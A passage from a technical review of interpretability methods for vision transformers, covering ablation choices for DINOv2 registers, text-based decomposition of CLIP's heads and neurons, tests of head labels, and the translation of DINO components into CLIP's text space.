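*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) shows how much the choice of replacement values can matter. The experiments used a DINOv2 model with registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Setting the registers to zero after every layer lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on the final CLS token from 67.3% to 48.4%. Replacing them with their average values gave 67.0%, and replacing them with registers from other images gave 67.8%.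 The large drop therefore came from the unnatural zeros, not from the loss of information about the image. Probes could read the class from individual registers, so this is another case where the result didn't depend on information that a probe could read.

The choice of readout also mattered. When Parodi and colleagues tested whether the embedding of one view of an image was closest to that of another view of the same image, zeroing the registers lowered the score by only 0.6 points. This may be because zeroing moves all the embeddings in a similar way, which would preserve their neighbours but move them across a fixed classifier's boundaries. However, they do not say whether they retrained the classifier after each ablation. Matching two views of one photograph is also easier than naming its class.

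A fixed probe measures whether information has moved away from the direction it was trained to read, while a retrained probe measures whether the information is still available in any form it can learn. Li and colleagues took the part of the activations that their same-object probe reads, shuffled it among the patches of each image, and then trained new heads to outline individual objects. The overlap with the true outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, even though the new heads could adapt to the damage. A fixed head might have shown a larger drop, but some of that drop could have come from activations unlike those it was trained on.

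## CLIP's attention heads and neurons scored against text prompts

A probe needs labelled examples of every property it detects. With CLIP, a researcher can describe the property in words instead, because the model already compares images with text. Researchers can therefore score almost any property a sentence can describe, but the score depends on the sentence used.

### From prompts to a classifier

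Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder each turn their input into a vector in a shared space. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowered the image's similarity to the other texts in its batch of 32,768 pairs.

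To use CLIP as a classifier, a researcher puts each class name into a template, such as "A photo of a dog.", and embeds the result. If z is the image embedding, t the text embedding for a class and s the learned scale, then

logit for the class = s · (z · t) / (|z| |t|)

and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. At s = 100, the highest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, a lead of 0.03 in cosine similarity becomes a lead of 3 in the logit. With two classes, that gives the leader a probability of 95%, so small contributions to the cosine can decide the answer. The text embeddings do the same job as the weight vectors of a class head, except that a researcher can create a new one by writing a new prompt.

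The prompt's wording affects how well this works. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine, and "boxer" could be a dog or an athlete. Adding "A photo of a" before the class name raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging over 80 templates, including "A photo of a big" and "A photo of a small", added another 3.5 points.

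Radford and colleagues average the text embeddings, not the probabilities, so each class still has a single direction. A component's score against that direction is, up to a constant factor, its average score against the 80 prompts. Averaging dilutes the effect of words that only some templates contain, such as "big", but preserves the effect of words they all share, such as "photo".

### Splitting the embedding into heads and tokens

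Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the additive residual stream to score individual parts of CLIP's vision transformer against text. Leaving out the final LayerNorm for now, the image embedding is

z = P · (starting CLS vector) + Σ P · (attention output at CLS) + Σ P · (MLP output at CLS)

where the sums run over layers and P is the linear map from the last layer to the shared space. The attention output splits further, because each head adds up contributions from all the tokens. The contribution of token i through head h in layer l is

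c(i, l, h) = α(i, l, h) · P · W(l, h) · x(i, l − 1)

Here α is the attention weight from the CLS token to token i, W is the head's combined value and output matrix, and x is the token's state on entering the layer. Summing c over tokens gives one head's contribution, and summing it over layers and heads gives one image position's contribution.

Each term is a vector in the shared space, so its dot product with a prompt's text direction t is its direct effect on that prompt's score. These dot products add up to z · t. Dividing a term's dot product by |z| and |t| gives its contribution to the cosine similarity.

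The final LayerNorm comes between the CLS vector and P, and it isn't linear:

LN(x) = γ ∗ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, ε is a tiny constant, and ∗ multiplies entry by entry. Gandelsman and colleagues record μ and σ during the normal run and then treat them as constants. They merge the factor γ / √(σ² + ε) into P and divide the remaining term, β − μγ / √(σ² + ε), equally among all the attention terms.

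The sum is then exact again for the image as the model processed it. The equal split adds the same amount to every head's score on a given image, so it can change a score's sign but not the ranking of the heads. A different convention could change the ranking, such as subtracting each head's own mean from its output, since these means also add up to μ. As in the language-model work, fixing σ means the scores leave out how the normalisation would change if a component were removed.

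### Which layers write the answer

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced direct contributions with their averages over the ImageNet validation set and measured zero-shot accuracy (accuracy using class prompts, without training a classifier). The table shows the result of doing this for all the MLP blocks at once.

| Model | Intact | MLP contributions averaged | Points lost |
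|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

They then averaged the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell drastically.

The experiment removed only each MLP block's direct contribution to the final embedding. The blocks still ran, and later heads still received their outputs, so the result doesn't mean that CLIP could do without its MLP blocks.

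Accuracy also does not reflect contributions that raise the score of every class prompt equally, but it avoids the distortion that the embedding's length can cause in a single cosine score.

### How TextSpan labels a head

A head's score against one prompt says little about the head's general role. TextSpan, the labelling algorithm from the same paper, searches for a set of descriptions that together account for how the head's output varies between images:

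1. Run the model on a set of images and store the head's contribution for each.
2. Embed a pool of candidate descriptions and project them onto the space that the head's outputs occupy.
3. Take the dot product of every description with every stored output, and choose the description whose dot products vary most across images.
4. Remove the chosen direction from all the outputs and all the descriptions, so that the next choice has to explain something else.
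5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is long enough.

Gandelsman and colleagues applied this to the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L, with a pool of 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. One head's list began with "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and another's began with descriptions of photos of the letters V, F and D. Other lists had no obvious theme. The top five sentences for one head in layer 20 mentioned a police car, Laos, an alpine chalet, a small object and a desert sandstorm. The paper suggests that such heads may have no coherent role, may respond to something missing from the pool, or may only make sense together with other heads.

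As a check, they replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto 60 descriptions and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. This small drop is weak evidence that the descriptions are apt. Each contribution is a list of 768 numbers, but a head in ViT-L has only 64 internal dimensions, so its outputs occupy a space of about 64 dimensions. Any 60 independent directions in that space would keep most of it, whatever the descriptions said. Stronger evidence is that the ChatGPT sentences beat both common English words and random directions at every list size from 10 to 60.

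A stronger test used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds. Models tend to rely on the background and misclassify waterbirds on land. Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists, picked out the heads that seemed to represent location, and replaced each one's direct contribution with its average across images. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

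| Model | Intact | Best of five random sets of ten heads | Location heads | Points gained with location heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 11.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 25.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 6.1 |

Removing the labelled heads helped most in all three models. But for ViT-L, removing the best random set of heads gained 10 of the 25 points, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on knowing what the heads do.

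### One prompt or a contrast between two

Suppose three heads contribute to the embedding of a dog photograph. One encodes that the image is a photograph, another encodes features common to animals, and the third encodes the shape of a dog's muzzle. The table gives their scores against three prompts and some contrasts.

| Head | "Dog" | "Cat" | "Car" | Dog minus cat | Dog minus car | Dog minus the average of all three |
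|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.020 |
| Muzzle | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.023 |

The photograph head ranks first and the muzzle head last when heads are scored against "dog" alone. The photograph head scores well because every prompt contains "A photo of a", so its effect cancels when two prompts are contrasted. The animal head raises the score of every animal prompt, so its effect cancels when "dog" is contrasted with "cat", but it ranks first when "dog" is contrasted with "car".

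A single prompt suits image search, where the goal is to explain why an image matches a caption. Explaining a choice between two classes requires a contrast between two prompts, as with class logits. Scoring a head against that contrast takes only one dot product, with the difference between the two text embeddings.

The last column uses the average of all the prompts as the alternative. Gandelsman and colleagues similarly subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet class descriptions from their heatmaps of image positions. Subtracting the average removes what all the prompts share without having to choose a single alternative, but the result depends on which classes are in the list. Adding more animals to the list in the example would shrink the animal head's score.

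### What the pool of descriptions leaves out

TextSpan can only choose labels from its pool. After seeing their first results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more sentences on the themes they had found, such as colours and letters. The additions make the pool more complete, but they also make it easier for a head to get five phrases about colour than five about something nobody thought to add.

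With CLIP, the researcher has to decide what to include in the pool, whereas a language model's own vocabulary can serve as the pool. For example, *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025; also a chapter of *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, 2026) scores attention heads in generative models against the rows of the vocabulary matrix.

The choice of images also matters, because TextSpan relies on variation across them. A head that responds to X-rays would show little variation on a set of holiday photographs. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) avoids this problem by using no images. It finds the main directions in each head's value-output matrix and matches them to a pool of concepts. The labels therefore describe what the head can write, which may differ from what it usually writes, and they still depend on the concept pool.

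Some features may have no caption that identifies them. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP's prompts with linear classifiers trained on the same image embeddings. The prompts were 10 to 25 points less accurate on most datasets and came within 3 points on only five. For flower species and satellite images, they did worse than a classifier trained on one example per class. The embedding therefore contains information about these classes that prompts with the class names don't capture. A head that supplies this information could score close to zero on the class prompts even if a trained classifier relies on it heavily.

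### Neurons and the path through later heads

The same text readout can give very different results for the same component, depending on which path through the network the researcher measures. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) showed this for single neurons in the MLP blocks.

The two usual measures made these neurons look unimportant. Their direct effects were negligible, as the ablation of the MLP blocks had suggested. Their total effects were small because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers compensate for a loss, so removing one neuron hardly changes the output. (The paper calls the total effect the "indirect effect".)

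A neuron in an MLP block mostly acts by changing an image token that a later attention head then reads. If p(i) is the neuron's activation at token i and w is the fixed vector that it writes, the neuron adds p(i) · w to that token. The second-order effect is the part of this that later heads carry to the CLS token:

φ = Σ p(i) · α(i, l, h) · P · W(l, h) · w

The sum runs over all later layers l, all their heads h and all tokens i, with the attention weights from the normal run. The result is again a vector in the shared space, so it can be scored against a text direction. The sum leaves out the neuron's effects through later neurons and its influence on where later heads attend. The experiments also include the LayerNorms, again with their statistics fixed.

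Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the total effect of all the neurons in layer 9 of a ViT-B/32, and then only their second-order effect.

| Effect removed | ImageNet accuracy afterwards | Variance explained by one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Both rows concern the same neurons and the same readout, so the difference comes from which path was ablated. To remove the total effect, the researchers averaged the neurons' activations and let the model run on, so later layers could compensate. To remove the second-order effect, they averaged its contribution to the final embedding, where later layers could not compensate. The 52.3% figure is therefore the better guide to how CLIP would perform without these neurons, and the 29.6% figure is the better guide to how much they normally contribute through attention.

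The second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, and on the other images, replacing the effect with its mean barely changed accuracy. An average over all images can therefore hide what a neuron does, just as overall accuracy hid the importance of class-specific units in convolutional networks.

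They also found that each neuron writes approximately along one direction. Replacing a neuron's second-order effect with a multiple of a single vector, plus a constant, barely reduced accuracy. Yet in layer 9, one direction explained less than half of the variance. The remaining variance evidently matters little for ImageNet classification, but it might matter for another readout.

### What the neurons' labels can predict

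To label a neuron, Gandelsman and colleagues approximated its direction by a weighted sum of text embeddings. The labels again depended on the pool of candidate texts. For neuron 2914, the top four from a pool of image descriptions were about a stretch limousine, a pinstripe suit, a celebrity endorsement and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. A pool of common words gave "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". Both lists include vehicles, but nothing in the second suggests dogs or suits. The approximation needed 128 descriptions per neuron to approach the original accuracy, so the top four are only a small part of it.

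The researchers used this mixture of concepts to test the labels. If a neuron that supports "deer" over "dog" also responds to an unrelated object, adding that object to a picture of a dog should push CLIP towards "deer". For each pair of classes, they took the difference between the two text embeddings and selected the 100 neurons most closely aligned with it. They then collected the words attached to those neurons and used a language model and an image generator to turn the words into pictures.

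The table shows how many pictures out of 100 fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs. For comparison, it includes words derived from total effects and words whose embeddings were closest to the difference between the classes.

| Pair of classes | Second-order effect | Total effect | Similar words | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird and frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
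| Ship and automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship and truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse and automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The second-order labels did best for every pair, though for horses and for birds the margin was within the variation between runs. Most of the pictures failed to fool the model. The experiment is still good evidence for the labels because it tests them on new images instead of on the activations that produced them. It is also evidence for using the second-order path, since total effects led to worse predictions about the same model.

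### Neuron-head pairs in CLIP-ResNet

CLIP also comes in convolutional versions, whose output doesn't split into a sum over layers because a nonlinear function follows every residual addition. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, found a way to split the last step. These models end with a single attention layer that pools the final feature map into one vector, so the embedding is

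z = Σ α(i, h) · x(i, n) · W(n, h)

where x(i, n) is the activation of neuron n at position i, and W(n, h) is the vector through which head h passes that neuron on to the output. The sum runs over neurons, heads and positions. Each pair of a neuron and a head has its own contribution, which text can score as before.

They replaced each contribution with its projection onto one or more fixed directions, plus a constant, and measured ImageNet accuracy.

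| Approximation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0% |

The perfect score for neuron-head pairs follows from the formula, although Bu and Gandelsman present it as a finding. W(n, h) is the same for every image, so a pair's contribution is always a multiple of one vector. The results for whole neurons are informative because a neuron acts through many heads, in proportions that change from image to image.

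They also report that the contributions of pairs are sparser. Keeping 20% of the pairs and averaging the rest lowered accuracy by only about 5 points. Accuracy was nearly 38 points higher when keeping the top 10% of pairs than when keeping the top 10% of neurons. This comparison favours pairs, since a tenth of the pairs can include at least one path from far more than a tenth of the neurons.

A fixed direction doesn't guarantee a good label. The strongest words for neuron 624 were "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". When that neuron was paired with head 21, "butterfly" was well ahead of every other word, but the images that activated the pair most showed clothing with butterflies on it, and "butterfly" doesn't cover the clothing. Another pair responded mostly to images of people, but its strongest word was "cnn". The candidate labels were all single English words, and a phrase might have fitted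 better. Some pairs still responded to several unrelated things.

### Do the head labels hold up?

How coherent TextSpan's lists seem depends heavily on who judges them. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) counted by hand the heads with at least three descriptions matching the head's label. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) used ChatGPT to name the common theme of each head's top five descriptions, and counted a description as matching only if three other language models all agreed. The table uses the three-match threshold for both.

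| Model and training data | Checked by hand | Checked by language models |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 44% | 75% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 15% | 63% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 35% | 79% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 17% | 77% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 45% | 66% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 56% | 84% |

The unanimity rule produces much higher figures, although one would expect lower ones. Vague labels may be part of the reason. Several heads with five matches out of five have labels such as "Visual", "Descriptive" or "Subjects", which would fit almost any description of an image.

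Madasu and colleagues then tested whether heads with consistent labels matter more, by setting their attention weights to zero. This measures a total effect, whereas TextSpan describes direct effects. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, removing the heads with five matches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.1% to 63.9%. Removing the heads with at most one match lowered it only to 76.4%, but by the paper's percentages there were about four of these heads, compared with ten that had five matches. Removing random sets of the same size as the consistent set is a fairer comparison, and it also lowered accuracy less than removing the consistent heads.

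The pattern did not hold in every model. In the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, removing the consistent heads lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 82.8% to 78.9%, while removing the inconsistent heads, which were fewer, lowered it to 75.4%. A head without a clear label can therefore still be important.

How well a label predicts what its head does varies by concept. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, removing heads labelled as location heads lowered accuracy from 22.8% to 14.1% on a dataset of photographs from 211 countries, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. The evidence is much weaker for object heads. Removing them from a ViT-B/32 lowered object classification accuracy from 87.6% to 86.0%, only slightly more than removing location heads (87.0%) or colour heads (87.2%).

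A different readout can even change the sign of a head's importance. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated the 144 heads of a ViT-B one at a time and measured how well the model then retrieved matching images and captions. Removing a single head improved average recall by up to 1.2%, and removing all the harmful heads together improved it further.

Some recent work builds on the labels without testing them in this way. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, sort the heads of a ViT-B/16 by how widely their TextSpan descriptions spread over clusters of concepts. With P the share of a head's descriptions in each cluster, the measure is

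concept entropy = −Σ P log₂ P

A head whose descriptions all concern colour scores 0, and one whose descriptions divide equally between four clusters scores 2. Ma and colleagues treat high-scoring heads as generalists and protect them during fine-tuning. But the entropy measures only the variety of the words, so a head could score high either because it serves many purposes or because the pool lacks a phrase for its only purpose.

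In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that read writing in images, without using any descriptions. They trained a sparse dictionary for each head, which splits its output into many features, and collected the images that activate each feature. A feature probably represents an object if its images resemble one another, as pictures of Siamese cats do, and text if they have little in common except similar words. The researchers measured resemblance by the average cosine similarity between the images' CLIP embeddings, and selected the heads that scored lowest within their layer.

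In the selected heads, the researchers redirected all of the CLS token's attention from the image to the CLS token itself. On one set of photographs with misleading words written on them, average accuracy across five CLIP models rose from 45.6% to 82.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81.5% to 80.5%. These results support the idea that particular heads specialise in reading text, as TextSpan's lists of letters had suggested. The researchers used prompts only to measure accuracy, so their selection of heads did not depend on the wording of a description.

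## DINO components translated into CLIP's text space

Researchers can score CLIP's components against a sentence because CLIP was trained to place images and captions in one space. DINO, by contrast, is a vision transformer trained only on images, to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Its successor, DINOv2, was trained in a similar way on a larger collection of images. Neither model has a class head or a text encoder, so the output of one of DINO's attention heads is a list of 768 unlabeled numbers.

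In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) split a model's final embedding into contributions from its components. They then translated each contribution into CLIP's space, where they could name it by scoring it against CLIP's text embeddings. They applied this method to DINO, DINOv2 and three classifiers trained with labels: DeiT, Swin (which computes attention within small windows and merges neighbouring patches) and MaxViT (which mixes attention with convolution).

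### Splitting the embedding automatically

The earlier decomposition of CLIP used a formula derived by hand for one architecture. Swin and MaxViT would each need a new one. RepDecompose, the first half of the method, instead works from the record of operations that the software keeps while the model runs. It starts at the final embedding and goes backwards:

1. At an addition, it follows both inputs separately.
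2. At any other linear operation, such as multiplication by a weight matrix, it goes on to the input and applies the operation to each piece it finds there.
3. Where a linear operation sums over tokens or joins the outputs of several heads, it keeps the terms apart.
4. At a nonlinear operation, it stops and treats the output as one piece.

As in the work on CLIP, the method fixes the statistics of the final LayerNorm and divides constant terms equally among the pieces, so the pieces add up to the embedding. It also cuts the record of the computation at each component's input, so each piece is only that component's direct effect on the embedding.

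For DINO, the decomposition gave 65 components, which matches 12 attention heads and one MLP block in each of the last five layers. A single remainder holds everything from earlier layers.

### One linear map per component

CompAlign, the second half, translates the pieces. If c(i) is the contribution of component i and z_CLIP is CLIP's embedding of the same image, it trains one linear map f(i) for each component to minimise

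loss = average of [1 − cos(Σ f(i)c(i), z_CLIP)] + λ Σ ‖f(i)ᵀf(i) − I‖

The first term is small when the sum of the translated contributions points the same way as CLIP's embedding. The second term is a penalty that is zero when every map is orthogonal. Orthogonal maps rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. I is the identity matrix, and λ, set to 1/768, controls the strength of the penalty. Training needs images but no labels.

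The penalty discourages maps that stretch some directions more than others, because such maps can change what a component seems to do. Suppose a head's output varies by 3 units along a shape direction and by 1 unit along a texture direction. If a map shrinks the shape direction to a fifth and leaves the texture direction unchanged, the variations become 0.6 and 1, and the head seems to respond mainly to texture instead of shape.

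Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore set two conditions. Within a component, if u is no longer than v, then f(i)u must be no longer than f(i)v. The same must hold between components, so that f(i)u is no longer than f(j)v. They prove that only orthogonal maps with a common scale satisfy both:

- If u and v have equal length, the first condition applies in both directions, so their translations also have equal length. Every vector of length one therefore gets the same new length c, and since the map is linear, it multiplies all lengths by c.
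- Applying the second condition in both directions to a single vector shows that all the maps share the same c.
- Lengths determine dot products, because u · v = ¼(|u + v|² − |u − v|²). A map that multiplies every length by c therefore multiplies every dot product by c², which means that fᵀf = c²I.

The penalty sets c to 1, which costs nothing because cosine similarity ignores overall scale.

The proof requires a target space with at least as many dimensions as the source. DINO's embedding has 768 dimensions, and the CLIP model in the paper's comparisons, a ViT-B/16, has a shared space of 512. If that space was also the target, every map had to send at least 256 independent directions to zero, and the conditions could hold only for the remaining directions.

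### The same output can get two different labels

Orthogonal maps preserve lengths, but each component's map can rotate its output differently. If t is the text direction for a prompt, the score of component i is

t · f(i)c(i) = (f(i)ᵀt) · c(i)

so the prompt corresponds to a different direction in DINO's own space for each component. With a class head, or with CLIP's own text directions, two heads that write the same vector get the same score. Here they may not.

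For example, suppose CLIP's space has two axes, "striped" and "grassy", and CLIP embeds a zebra photograph at (1, 1). Two DINO heads each write (1, 0). If one head's map leaves its input unchanged and the other's rotates it by 90 degrees, the translations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum matches CLIP's embedding exactly, and the penalty is zero. One head then counts as a stripe detector and the other as a grass detector, though nothing in DINO distinguishes them. Swapping the maps would fit equally well.

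The loss measures only the sum of the translated components, so an error in translating one can cancel an error in another. Real heads differ from each other across thousands of images, which limits this cancellation but doesn't rule it out. A single map for all components would avoid the problem, because it would translate the whole embedding and give each prompt one direction in DINO's space.

### How well the labels match on DeiT

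DeiT has its own class head, so researchers can label its components without CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan, the labelling algorithm from the work on CLIP, with DeiT's class vectors as the candidate descriptions. This gave each component a reference list of ten ImageNet classes. They then translated the components into CLIP's space and ran TextSpan again with CLIP's embeddings of the same classes.

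| Translation | Share of the ten labels that match | Average cosine distance to CLIP's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| One map per component, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| CompAlign | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Two random lists of ten from 1,000 classes would match at a rate of 0.01, so all three translations carry over some information. Separate maps did better than a single map despite their extra freedom. However, the paper did not test a single map with the penalty, so it's unclear whether separate maps would still do better if both had it.

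Even the best method recovered fewer than two labels in ten. For one component, DeiT's list was all furniture and interiors, including "wardrobe", "library" and "bathtub". CompAlign's list shared "bathtub", "dining table" and "shoji screen", and included the similar labels "filing cabinet" and "bookstore". But it also contained "snorkel", "red wolf", "Norwich Terrier" and "gyromitra", a mushroom.

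Exact matching is strict, since "bookstore" doesn't count as a match for "library". TextSpan's later choices also depend on its earlier ones, so one early difference can change the rest of the list. The 0.185 figure may therefore understate how well the labels convey a component's general theme.

DINO has no reference list, so its rate could be higher or lower than DeiT's. The researchers tuned the training settings on DeiT and reused them for the other models, which if anything favours DeiT. If DINO's rate is similar, about eight of the ten labels on a DINO head differ from those that a readout of its own would give, and the list does not show which eight. A broad theme across most of the list may be informative, but a single label is not good evidence of what the head does. A linear classifier trained on DINO's embeddings could supply a reference, but it would have the usual problems of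 probes.

### Scoring a component for a whole feature

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that several components often encode the same feature and that one component often encodes several. They therefore scored every component for every feature instead of giving each component one label. They described a feature by a handful of prompts. For location, these were "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". They turned the prompts' text embeddings into perpendicular directions b(1), b(2) and so on, which span the same space, and computed

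score = average over k of corr(b(k) · f(i)c(i), b(k) · Σ f(j)c(j))

where corr is the correlation across images. A component scores highly for location if its translated output rises and falls with that of the whole model along the location directions.

A correlation ignores constants, so a head that writes the same vector for every image does not raise its score by doing so. It also ignores size. Suppose the model's total along one direction is 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four images. A head that contributes 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 has a correlation of 1, while a head that contributes 1, 0, 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0.63. The first head ranks higher, even though it accounts for only 1% of the variation in the total and the second accounts for 40%. Because the score measures only agreement with the model's output, removing a component with a high score may have almost no effect.

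It can also reward features that merely occur together. A head that recognises camels will tend to agree with the model about deserts.

### A check with CLIP on both sides

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the score against a second measure. For each prompt, they computed the cosine similarity between the prompt and a component's translated output, then correlated it across images with the similarity between the prompt and CLIP's own image embedding. They compared the two measures' rankings of features for a given component and of components for a given feature.

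| Model | Rank correlation, components | Rank correlation, features |
|---|---|---|
| MaxViT | 0.849 | 0.681 |
| Swin | 0.801 | 0.628 |
| DINO | 0.723 | 0.714 |
| DINOv2 | 0.703 | 0.716 |
| DeiT | 0.684 | 0.531 |

The paper calls the second measure a proxy for ground truth, but it has almost everything in common with the first. Both use the same translated contributions and prompts. The main difference is that one compares a component with the model's translated total and the other with CLIP's embedding, which CompAlign trained the total to match. If that training had succeeded perfectly, the measures would differ only in the perpendicular directions and the division by length.

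Both measures would therefore miss a mistranslated component. If its map turned texture information towards CLIP's location directions, both would rank it as a location component. High correlations show that the total is close enough to CLIP's embedding to stand in for it, but not that the individual maps are right. An independent check would need data that didn't come from CLIP, such as images that people had labelled as striped or plain.

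### Removing layers

Balasubramanian and colleagues also used ImageNet accuracy, which doesn't depend on translating components, to measure which layers matter. Starting from the last layer, they replaced each layer's direct contribution with its average over the dataset, keeping each replacement in place as they moved to earlier layers.

Accuracy fell quickly to zero for CLIP and DINOv2 once the last few layers were removed. It declined gradually for DeiT, Swin, MaxViT and DINO, reaching zero only after more than half of the layers were removed. Removing the last four layers of MaxViT had minimal effect. The first few layers contributed little in any model.

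The four robust models all trained on ImageNet, with or without labels, while CLIP and DINOv2 trained on other images. The researchers conclude that training on ImageNet leads a model to store features useful for ImageNet redundantly across its layers. The contrast between DINO and DINOv2 supports this conclusion because neither model used labels, but the two also differ in patch size and training method. It would be better to compare DINO with a model trained in the same way on other images.

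The classifier could also explain part of the pattern. DINO and DINOv2 need a classifier from outside the model, and the paper does not specify which one it used. If that classifier separated classes by wider margins than CLIP's prompts do, accuracy would fall more slowly even if the layers were no more redundant than CLIP's.

DINO's 65 components come from five of its 12 layers, but its accuracy reached zero only after more than half of the layers were removed. Some of the information that identifies ImageNet classes must therefore come directly from earlier layers, which the component analysis combines into one remainder.

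### Evidence from outside CLIP's space

The best evidence for the translation comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In each model, Balasubramanian and colleagues chose ten components with high component-feature scores for location but not for birds, and replaced each component's direct contribution with its average. The table gives DINO's accuracy.

| Bird and background | Before | After |
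|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 98.5% | 94.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Landbird on water | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Landbird on land | 98.2% | 95.6% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 11.1 points. Overall, accuracy fell slightly where the background had been helping and rose where it had been misleading. The wrong background lowered accuracy by 18.5 points for waterbirds and 15.0 for landbirds before the intervention, and by 3.3 and 1.3 points afterwards. We would expect this if the ten components carried information about the background.

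The paper uses CLIP's text to choose the components but measures the outcome against the true bird labels. It doesn't specify the classifier. If the classifier takes DINO's own embedding as input, CLIP has no part in scoring the result, but a classifier that used CLIP's prompts on the translated embedding would make the test less independent.

The paper reports no comparison with random sets of ten components, so, as with CLIP's ViT-L, some of the improvement may not depend on which components were chosen. The test also covers only location, the feature on which DINO's two component rankings agreed best (0.833, compared with 0.657 for texture). The gains were smaller in the other models without a text encoder: 8.2 points for DeiT, 3.7 for Swin and MaxViT, and 1.1 for DINOv2, which was already at 96.7%.

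Two other results also use the models' own spaces or human labels. In the first, the researchers used the scores to select components for a feature, then searched for similar images with those components' untranslated outputs. For a handbag with a leopard print, searches with the pattern components returned leopards, and searches with the fabric components returned other glossy bags. These are selected examples, and the researchers adjusted the number of components for each image. In the second, they used text scores of individual tokens to outline objects. On DINO, this beat two earlier heatmap methods on all three of the paper's measures, though by only 0.811 to 0.808 on one.

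### What a borrowed vocabulary leaves out

DINO may represent things that CLIP does not. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features by training one sparse autoencoder on SigLIP (an image-text model similar to CLIP), DINOv2 and a supervised ViT. At each training step, the autoencoder encoded one model's activations and used that code to reconstruct the activations of all three. Many features were common to all three models, but some were active only in DINOv2, including features for depth, perspective and geometry.

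This suggests that DINOv2 gives these properties more prominence than the other two models do. It doesn't prove that the other two lack them, since Sanghavi's probes found depth in a ViT trained only to classify. Training a translation to reproduce an image-text embedding does little to ensure that it preserves these properties correctly. CompAlign penalizes its maps for shrinking anything, so information that CLIP's embedding lacks still gets mapped to some direction in CLIP's space. TextSpan then labels it with whichever descriptions happen to lie in that direction. A head that responds to converging lines might be labeled "corridor" or "railway".

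Allowing components to go unlabelled would help. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) does this for single neurons in DINOv2 and other vision transformers. It compares each neuron's activations across a set of images with CLIP's scores for a list of words, and leaves the neuron unlabelled if the best match is below a threshold.

### Bringing text to DINO instead

Newer methods align text with DINO in other ways, mostly to outline objects named in a prompt. In *Talking to DINO*, Barsellotti, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) reverse the translation by training a small network to map CLIP's text embeddings into the space of DINOv2's patch tokens, leaving DINOv2 unchanged. Each prompt then has one direction in DINOv2's own space, which removes the ambiguity of separate maps.

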